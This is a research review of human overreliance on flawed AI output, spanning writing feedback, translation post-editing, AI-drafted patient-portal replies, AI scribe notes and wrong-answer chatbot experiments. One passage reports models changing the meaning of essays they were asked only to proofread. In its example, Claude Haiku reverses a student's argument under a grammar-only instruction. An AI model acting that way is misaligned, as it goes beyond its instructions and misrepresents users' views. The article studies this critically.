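Students who had to give reasons accepted significantly fewer of each of the four kinds of flawed suggestion. They accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, though this difference could easily be due to chance. If they had become more suspicious of all suggestions, they would have accepted fewer of the sound ones too.

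A third group could accept everything, reject everything or accept only some suggestions, which is closer to how commercial assistants present their edits. A technical fault spoiled the data on individual suggestions, but 20 of the 62 students (32%) chose to accept everything. Tao and colleagues had expected fewer people to do this when they had to decide on each suggestion separately, yet 31% of the decision-only group accepted all eight. Those students spent a median of 53 seconds on the whole list, compared with 121 seconds for the rest of their group. The notice about mistakes did not stop them, but because every group saw it, the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

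Students' most common written reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague approval, such as "it's reasonable". Other students relied on a general rule, such as that more evidence is always good, without asking whether the particular evidence was useful. Some repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion.

Students also sometimes rejected flawed suggestions for the wrong reasons. Only 14 of those who turned down the dubious theory mentioned that it might be false. More said that the theory contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and some objected to including any counterargument, which would also lead them to reject good advice. Most who rejected the illogical interpretation had spotted the faulty logic. They could find that flaw by reading the suggestion, but to recognise an invented theory they had to know the field or look the theory up.

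Giving a reason may have helped because it made students think, because it slowed them down, or because being asked for one hinted that something was wrong. The study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations. The later discussion of changes to presentation covers other ways to make people pause, such as the prompts for reflection on AI writing plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

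Tao and colleagues warn against treating 65% or 41% as rates for ordinary use, because half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce. The work was also ungraded, so accepting a flawed suggestion had little consequence for students. Nobody scored the revised proposals, and no group worked without suggestions, so the net effect on the quality of the proposals is unknown. The effect presumably differs by type of flaw, since few students would invent a theory and its references by themselves, but many might obscure their hypothesis with too much background.

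### Errors left in translations

Translators often correct a machine's draft instead of starting from scratch, which is called post-editing. Researchers who study it can use the errors the software makes by itself. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared how translators and experts in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) corrected machine translations of specialised texts.

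| | NLP experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passages corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Wrong passages changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Wrong passages left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Correct passages made wrong | 33 | 26 |

The NLP experts left 19% of the wrong passages unchanged, and the translators left 37%. Including failed repairs, 28% of the wrong passages were still wrong after the NLP experts' edits and 46% after the translators'. The NLP experts changed more of the text overall, which may be why they also introduced errors into more correct passages. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so these counts are not good evidence that translators are worse editors. Both groups left many errors even though their whole task was to correct the text, much like the programmers whom Tang and colleagues asked to repair Copilot's bugs.

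Highlighting likely errors does not reliably keep people from accepting them. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave 42 professional post-editors translations with suspect words highlighted, and found that the benefit depended on the text's subject, the language and how fast the editor worked.

### How similar the text is to the suggestion

In all of these experiments, someone had to decide which passages were wrong. Similarity measures avoid this by comparing the finished text with the suggestion. Welzel and Vincent, whose participants wrote about a short story, used four such measures. The simplest is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. It runs from 0, when the texts have no words in common, to 1, when they use the same set of words.

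Suppose a medical trial found that a drug reduced deaths in younger patients, but an assistant suggests "The drug reduced deaths in older patients". Three writers respond like this:

| Finished sentence | Words in both | Words in either | Similarity | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced deaths in older patients | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | No |
| The drug reduced deaths in younger patients | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | Yes |
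| Fewer elderly people died while taking it | 0 | 14 | 0.00 | No |

The second writer caught the error and scores 0.75. The third repeated it in different words and scores 0. A measure based on meaning would give the third sentence a higher score, but it would probably also score the second one highly, because it differs from the suggestion by only one word. None of these scores depends on what the trial found.

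Two people who write about the same story will use some of the same words by chance. To allow for this, Welzel and Vincent also compared the suggestion with texts by people who had not seen it. Each participant did one task with AI and one without. Average Jaccard similarity was 0.093 without the suggestion and 0.108 with it, a small difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050). The match in positive or negative tone rose more clearly, from 0.040 to 0.092. Similarity in meaning was already 0.642 without the suggestion, and its rise to 0.676 could be due to chance.

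Most of the effect came from a task in which the assistant supplied a complete answer to a question about the story. When participants had to rewrite the final scene and the assistant gave them just an outline, only the match in tone increased significantly. People may copy less from an outline, or a creative task may leave them less to copy. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because each task came with only one kind of help.

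The amount of editing is just as ambiguous, because someone who makes few changes may be careless or may be editing text that needs few. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers editing scientific abstracts changed AI-written ones less than human-written ones, although those with doctorates changed the AI-written ones more. The paper attributes the difference mainly to features of the text such as readability.

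### Edits that change the meaning

A programmer can run a suggested function and check the result against the task's requirements, but there is no equivalent test for prose, and many edits change a text's meaning without making it plainly wrong. For example, whether the plural "regressions" is an error depends on how many analyses the writer ran, which an outside marker may be unable to find out.

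Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied how much models change the meaning of text they edit. They asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, sometimes with instructions to correct only the grammar. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students had in their own revisions, and tended to shift all the essays in the same direction.

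One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku was supposed to correct only the grammar, but it changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the student's conclusion, which the new reason contradicts. A reader checking only for grammar would find nothing wrong. The models had also received an expert's comments on the content and language of each draft, so some of the changes may have been attempts to follow that advice. Nobody asked the students whether they would have accepted the edits.

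Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot running on GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took neither side was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on the chatbot than among those without one. But the participants chose how much to use it, and people with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

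In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political questions, then gave them AI versions based on their notes, their own paragraph or a numerical rating of their opinion. Participants could edit each AI version until it reflected their view, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and mostly in small ways.

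More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On scales of 0 to 100, they judged the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when reading the AI versions than when reading the paragraphs people had written themselves. The writers had said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such effects did not reliably change how often people edited.

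People approved text that gave an impression they said they did not want, but it is unclear whether this was overreliance. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. A confident paragraph might misrepresent a hesitant writer or express what the writer believed but had put badly. The readers' ratings show that the impression changed, but not which version was more accurate.

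Researchers who want a clear score therefore tend to plant misspellings or fictitious references, so they don't test edits like the one that reversed the student's argument. They can score a wider range of errors when they have records to check the text against, as with AI drafts of doctors' replies to patients.

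## AI-drafted replies to patients, in simulation and in use

Most American health systems let patients write to their doctors through a secure website called a patient portal. Message volume has grown sharply since the pandemic, and many hospitals now use a language model to draft the replies. The doctor sees the draft next to the patient's message and can edit it or write a new reply. In an experiment with errors planted in the drafts, doctors left most of the errors uncorrected. In actual use, however, hospital records show that clinicians ignore most of the drafts.

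### Four planted errors in 18 drafts

In the experiment, published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI draft to review and edit. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

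In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed the errors in an average of 66.6% of the flawed drafts. Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of them. Only one physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error in it.

For each flawed draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians, or at most nine people, sent it without any edits. At least 13 missed the error in each draft, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in.

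Only five physicians flagged the draft about the sick child. Ketoacidosis can cause vomiting and stomach pain, so advice about a stomach virus seems reasonable until the doctor rereads the parent's message and works out the diagnosis again. The error in the blood clot draft was similarly hard to spot because it was a missing warning.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 80% said they reduced mental workload and 75% believed they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspected that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. They also suggested that a plausible answer stops people from considering other diagnoses, and that overworked doctors welcome anything that promises relief. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also had no group writing replies without drafts, so it cannot show whether the drafts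 led to more errors than the physicians would have made alone.

### Eye doctors with and without drafts

A smaller experiment in *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) did include unaided answers. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. The researchers did not plant errors in the drafts.

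Doctors who could edit the draft directly changed only 34 of the 144 answers. One said he had left in the model's advice to wait a week before washing one's hair because it was "not completely wrong", although he would have said two weeks. But the doctors did catch some plain mistakes. One corrected a draft's claim that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during the operation, and another had the model remove it.

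Other doctors then rated the answers without being told how they were written. They rated as harmful 14 answers written from scratch, seven edited drafts and five answers revised by instruction. Both kinds of assisted answer also scored significantly better for accuracy and completeness. The net effect was therefore favourable, even though the doctors using AI let through advice they disagreed with.

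The unaided answers were a weak comparison, however, averaging 90 characters (about one short sentence) against 335 for the edited drafts. Doctors might have written more to a real patient. The raters may also have been able to tell from the length which answers had come from a model.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

In hospitals, clinicians can ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied 919 replies at a Dutch university hospital. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers three more deployments, by the teams of English, Garcia and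 Afshar.

| Deployment | Staff | Drafts used |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 75 | 19.4% |
| Dutch hospital | 100 | 58% |
| English and colleagues | 119 | 12% |
| Garcia and colleagues | 162 | 20% |
| Afshar and colleagues, at first | 27 | 17.5% |
| Afshar and colleagues, follow-up | 44 | 35.8% |

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. The New York system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. The 19.4% is presumably a share of the answered messages, because if it were a share of all messages, nearly every reply would have used a draft. Afshar's follow-up added 17 nurses to the original 27 physicians, which may explain some of the increase.

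The Dutch figure counts every reply that a doctor began from the draft, even if they then deleted the draft's text. Of those 529 replies, only 227 (a quarter of all replies in the study) matched the draft by 10% or more on a measure of shared words. Use varied widely between departments, with neurologists starting from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%. To comply with European rules on medical devices, the hospital had instructed the model not to give medical advice, so its drafts may have offered fewer chances for clinical error than American ones.

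Clinicians also edit most of the drafts they use. In Afshar's deployment, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that drafts in hospital pilots almost always needed editing before clinicians sent them. In Biro's experiment, by contrast, more than a third of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited.

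These deployments mostly used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, so clinicians might use more of the drafts from current models.

### Rewriting a draft that was not wrong

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 146,000 conversations at Dartmouth's hospital system. The researchers explain that clinicians wrote the replies between 2020 and 2024, and that the hospital does not use the team's models for live messages. The team used most of the conversations to train models, then compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to several hundred messages. People often mistake the study for a record of AI drafts in use. The university's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, calls it a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

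The researchers estimated how much editing a draft would save by counting what a clinician would have to add and remove to turn it into their own reply. Suppose the clinician's reply has four sentences and the draft has eight, two of which match. The draft then covers half of the reply, and a quarter of the draft is usable. The harmonic mean of these two shares, a type of average, is 0.33, which the researchers read as a 33% saving in edits.

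The best models scored 25% to 26%. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored 24%. By this measure, clinicians would rewrite about three-quarters of what a colleague had written, so a clinician's decision to discard or rewrite an AI draft is weak evidence that the draft was wrong.

The comparison also revealed omissions, which are easy to miss because, as with a missing line of code, nothing on the screen shows them. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but small models without special instructions or training did so in only 2%. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

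### How clinicians can ignore most drafts and still miss errors

The experiment and the hospital records measure different stages of the same process. A clinician first decides whether to use a draft, then checks it if they do. The hospitals mainly recorded that first decision, while the physicians in Biro's experiment had to deal with every draft.

Suppose clinicians answer 1,000 messages, each with a draft, and 100 of the drafts have a serious error. They use 200 drafts, chosen for reasons unrelated to the errors, so about 20 of those are flawed. If they miss two-thirds of the errors, as the physicians in the experiment did, they send about 13 replies with serious errors. They ignored 80% of the drafts and accepted only 13% of the flawed ones, but they missed 67% of the errors in the drafts they used.

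Fewer errors will reach patients if clinicians reject flawed drafts more often than sound ones, but clinicians also choose drafts for their style. In New York, physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) found that clinicians rated drafts from two hospital-run models above those from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. A hospital could therefore make its drafts more popular with clinicians without making them much more accurate.

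Greater use of the drafts would increase the number of errors sent. In New York, changes to the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. In the example, the same increase would raise the number of wrong replies from eight to 13, unless the new instructions also made the drafts more accurate or clinicians checked them more carefully.

The two-thirds figure may not hold in a real clinic. A doctor who knows the patient might notice an error that a stranger would miss, but might also be answering messages late in the evening after a full day of appointments. A draft can also influence someone who does not use it. One of Sharma's eye surgeons worried that the answers "can manipulate our thinking". If a doctor reads a draft saying that a child probably has a stomach bug, then opens a blank reply and writes the same thing in their own words, they would count as not having used the draft.

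### What an audit log cannot show

An audit log records when people take actions in a medical records system, such as opening a message or starting a reply. Researchers can also compare the draft with the reply the clinician sent. Neither source shows whether the reply was right, because the amount of editing does not show whether errors remain, as is also true of suggested edits to essays.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues give an example from the Dutch hospital. A patient who had recently had norovirus asked about sending in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, and the doctor wrote four weeks after the virus. The texts alone do not show whether three weeks would have spoiled the test or whether this doctor was just more cautious.

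To settle such questions, someone with medical knowledge has to read the message, the patient's records and the reply. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, came close to this at Stanford, where they collected 146,681 patient messages with both the AI draft and the reply that the clinician sent. A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57, mostly in clinical reasoning. The researchers had chosen many of the 100 because an automated checker had flagged them, so the share among all drafts was probably lower. The physician did not judge the replies, so the study does not show how many of these errors reached patients.

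The automated checker could not replace the physician. It assigned exactly the same error labels as the physician in 33% of cases, or 50% when it was also given clinicians' replies to similar messages.

### Corrections to AI-written visit notes

Many doctors also use an AI scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the note for the patient's record. The doctor was in the room and can check the note against memory, which they cannot do with a draft reply to a message.

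*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month trial from 2024 at the University of California, Davis. Physicians rated 356 draft notes from their own appointments and found that 18% left something out and 11.5% contained invented information. In 19 drafts (5.3%), an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

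The scribe's supplier provided editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. If serious errors were as common in those 143 notes as in the rated ones, about eight notes would have gone into patients' records with a serious error. The true number could be much lower, because doctors have good reason to leave a correct note alone. The researchers did not match the errors to the edits, so they could not tell how many errors the physicians had fixed.

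Physicians do correct matters of substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Tests and procedures came up in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30% and medicines in 27%, while only 7% concerned tone or how certain the note sounded. One clinician changed the twice-daily dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 milligrams. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to" where the AI scribe had overstated a cause. But the researchers selected notes that clinicians had edited and did not check whether the final versions were correct, so the study doesn't show which errors clinicians missed.

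Some evidence suggests that reviewers catch most errors in notes. In *For the record*, a review of the research, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) cite a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition only turns spoken words into text, while an AI scribe also selects what to include. O'Kane and colleagues report that omissions account for most errors in AI-written notes and may be especially hard for reviewers to spot.

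## Experiments with wrong chatbot answers

When a question has one right answer, researchers can compare people who got that answer from a chatbot, people who got a wrong one and people who got no help. This lets them measure the benefit of right answers separately from the harm of wrong ones. Some experiments leave out one of the three groups, and their results are easy to misread.

### Errors spread through a conversation

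Liu and colleagues recruited 77 people from two universities to work with a chatbot running on GPT-4. Participants had 15 minutes for each task. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give errors the researchers had chosen and defend them with plausible reasons if anyone objected.

| Task | Planted errors | How people could check |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking | Common sense |
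| Summarise a 700-word scientific article | 11 altered details | Compare with the article |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false facts, such as wrong admission prices | Search the web |

In the article, for example, sneezing flushes out particulates, but the chatbot's summary changed this to cells.

No one in this study had an accurate chatbot, and people worked unaided only on a second version of the ranking task. For that task, Liu and colleagues calculated how much worse each person did with the chatbot than without it, then rescaled the results from 0 for the person who fared best to 1 for the person who fared worst. If the chatbot improved the best result by 10 points and made the worst one 30 points worse, someone it did not affect would score 0.25. The scores rank people but do not measure how much harm the wrong answers did.

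For the other two tasks, the score was the share of all the planted errors that ended up in a person's work. This can understate how often people accepted the errors they saw. The chatbot gave the false facts about Copenhagen only when the conversation reached the relevant subject, so a person who never asked about museums, for example, could not accept a wrong museum price.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether they could recognise overreliance from people's mouse and keyboard activity. They cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. Of the 154 groups it found, 54 passed checks on data held back for testing, and 18 of those were associated with clearly high or low overreliance.

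People who kept many errors in their travel plans typically pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left it unedited. Those who kept few pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the result. On the ranking task, people who kept many errors switched between the chatbot and the answer sheet for nearly every item, while those who kept few read the chatbot's answer once and then finished alone. People who read the task before turning to the chatbot also tended to keep fewer errors.

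The copying result is partly circular, because anyone who pastes in a whole itinerary with false prices will end up with false prices in their own. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and set the time limits so that they would need it, which made copying a sensible way to finish.

Nine people, all on the ranking task, paused and went back to the chatbot to question its answer, but still ended up relying on it heavily. They raised objections such as the lack of air on the moon, and one participant wrote of such a discussion that "it convinced me". Checking a suspected error with the chatbot that made it could not work here because the chatbot had been instructed never to back down, though it might have worked with one that was allowed to correct itself.

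### Wrong answers to trick questions

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. The participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

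In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 of the 359 participants worked alone and 238 had a GPT-4o assistant beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random and about equally often, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the assistant, and those who had it opened the chat on just over half of the questions.

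People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. These figures include the questions on which they never opened the chat. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

The 79.8% figure is an acceptance rate for flawed suggestions, but the assistant did not cause all of that acceptance. Its wrong answers were ones people often reach themselves, and those working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Someone who had already settled on the wrong answer "10 cents" before reading it in the chat still counts as having followed the assistant. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm.

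The assistant also made people more confident, although half of its answers were wrong. People who used it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those working alone. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over part of a task, as one does with a calculator. They counted anyone who opened the chat and followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, which happened 73.2% of the times someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong. But the data don't show how hard people thought, so someone who worked through the problem, made the usual mistake and found that the assistant agreed would also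 count as having surrendered.

People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often. The second result is hard to interpret, because people who do well on intelligence tests probably also get more of these questions right by themselves.

### Deadlines, money and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. The deadline lowered accuracy with and without the assistant, but it did not reliably change how well participants told right answers from wrong ones. When they opened the chat, they followed 72.3% of the wrong answers under the deadline and 74.6% without it.

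The deadline had a clearer effect on what happened after people rejected a wrong answer. In Shaw and Nave's combined analysis, people under time pressure rejected the wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than people without a deadline. Those under time pressure were more likely to replace one wrong answer with another. Some ran out of time, which counted as a wrong answer.

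The third experiment tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, while people without reward or feedback rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so general suspicion of the answers does not explain the difference.

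Shaw and Nave conclude that combining money and feedback reduced surrender but did not eliminate it. In the maze experiments described earlier, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, however, the same people got both the money and the feedback, so it cannot show which mattered.

### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, which they report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI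 Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors. The other half got recommendations into which the researchers had put errors for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, calls for subtle errors that a trained doctor should still be able to identify.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
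|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points, both far too large to be due to chance. The effect was probably larger in the flawed cases. If these averages cover all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the whole gap in reasoning scores came from the three flawed cases, where it would be about 23 points.

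Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations degrade doctors' performance by inducing automation bias. The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but it had no group working without AI, so it cannot show that wrong advice is worse than none. For example, if doctors would score 70% without AI and 85% with right advice, the groups given right and wrong advice would differ by 15 points even if wrong advice had no effect.

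Other trials suggest very different baselines. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan averaged 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trial with 50 American physicians and GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores in that trial were 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference.

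Qazi's doctors, given half-wrong advice, did far better than the first baseline for doctors working alone and about as well as the second. Neither comparison is reliable, because the trials tested different doctors and may have differed in how hard the cases were or how strictly the graders marked them.

The other Pakistani trial also found evidence of underreliance. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it, so the doctors apparently did not use some of the good advice available to them.

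### Two earlier experiments

A 2023 experiment with GPT-4 contributed much to the idea that AI can help with one task and harm another that looks just as difficult. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some guidance on writing requests (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, journal version 2026).

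The researchers chose a business problem that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, rather than planting errors. Consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with what people said in interviews. Without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, according to a summary of the study, Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). In the two groups with GPT-4, 60.0% and 70.6% did.

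The success rate was 19 percentage points lower with AI than without it, as MIT Sloan correctly reports. That is a relative drop of about 23%, not the 19% given in the journal abstract.

On 18 other tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants using it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The experiment does not show whether these gains were larger than the loss on the business problem, because that loss was measured differently, as a drop in the share of correct answers. Consultants could not easily tell whether a task suited GPT-4. The loss applies to one problem, chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it, and a later model might solve it.

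Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used errors that GPT-3.5 made on its own. They asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be misleading, and half were false. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw GPT-3.5's verdict with an explanation. The verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims.

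Overall, the explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. When the model was right, people were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for those who judged the same claims without help. When it was wrong, they were right 35% of the time, compared with 49%. The gain is clear, but the difference between 35% and 49% is less certain, because a two-sided test calculated from the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.1.

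Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Those who caught an error often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, the model said it was false that a man had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then explained that he had died in a Massachusetts town and been buried in the Bronx. A reader could find this mistake without knowing anything about the man, but a consistent explanation of a wrong verdict would offer no such clue. The other groups in the experiment saw source passages or arguments for both sides, remedies discussed later with other changes to presentation.

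### How the harm compares with the benefit

Shaw and Nave's first and third experiments and Si's have all three figures needed to compare the loss from wrong answers with the gain from right ones.

| | No help | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gain, points | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 25.2 | 14.3 |
| Shaw and Nave, third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 26.1 | 11.7 |
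| Shaw and Nave, third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 16.8 | 18.7 |
| Si and colleagues | 61% or 49% | 87% | 35% | 26 | 14 |

Si's row has two unaided figures, one for the claims the model got right and one for the claims it got wrong, which people found harder.

In three of the four rows, right answers helped more than wrong ones hurt. This can happen even if people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a person working alone is right with probability *p*, and replaces their own answer with the chatbot's a fraction *f* of the time, whether or not the chatbot is right. A right answer from the chatbot then raises their accuracy by *f*(1 − *p*), and a wrong one lowers it by *fp*. If *p* is below one half, the gain is larger than the loss, because the person had more wrong answers to correct than right ones to lose.

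In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people lost 14.3 of the 45.8 points they would have earned alone (31%) when the chatbot was wrong, and gained 25.2 of the 54.2 points they would have missed (46%) when it was right. People were therefore only somewhat more open to right answers than to wrong ones.

The same calculation makes the effect of reward and feedback look smaller. People with reward and feedback scored 15 points higher than those without when the chatbot was wrong, but they also scored 22 points higher with no assistant. Wrong answers lowered their score by 29% compared with working alone, almost the same as the 28% drop for people without reward or feedback. They may have rejected more wrong answers largely because they were working harder and solving more of the problems themselves. These percentages are rough because the unaided scores come from a single question per person.

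Wrong answers can reduce accuracy most among people who are already good at a task. The consultants solved the business problem 84.5% of the time without the chatbot, so perfect advice could have raised their accuracy by at most 15.5 percentage points, less than the 19 points they lost by using it.

How the gains and losses balance out depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If *q* is the share of wrong answers, *G* the gain from a right one and *L* the loss from a wrong one, the net effect on accuracy is:

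(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the assistant was wrong half of the time. Its correct answers raised people's overall accuracy by 12.6 points and its wrong answers lowered it by 7.2, so people with the assistant were about five points more accurate than those working alone, even though they followed four in five of the wrong answers they looked at. The assistant would have had to be wrong about 64% of the time to give no net benefit. For the people with reward and feedback, the break-even point was 47%, and their overall accuracy with the assistant (63.3%) was about the same as without it.

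### Chatbots that are wrong more or less often

Applying the formula to other error rates assumes that *G* and *L* stay the same when *q* changes, and there are several reasons to doubt this. Under that assumption, the values of *G* and *L* from the first experiment imply that an assistant that was wrong 10% of the time would raise accuracy by 21 points, and one that was wrong 80% of the time would lower it by six.

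In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who received feedback grew wary of the consistently wrong chatbot. If a chatbot is rarely wrong, people may stop checking its answers. They could then accept a larger share of the wrong answers but still make fewer errors overall. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers. If 500 are wrong and people accept 80% of those, they make 400 errors. If only 20 are wrong and people accept 95% of those, they make 19.

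The timing of errors may matter too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The radiologists might have been more careful if they had seen an error among the first ten. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice.

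A chatbot with a different error rate would also make its mistakes on different questions. Shaw and Nave assigned wrong answers at random, so easy and hard questions were equally likely to get one. A real model's errors are less evenly distributed. GPT-3.5 tended to be wrong about claims that people also found hard, which limited how much it could hurt them. But GPT-4 failed on a business problem that most consultants could solve.

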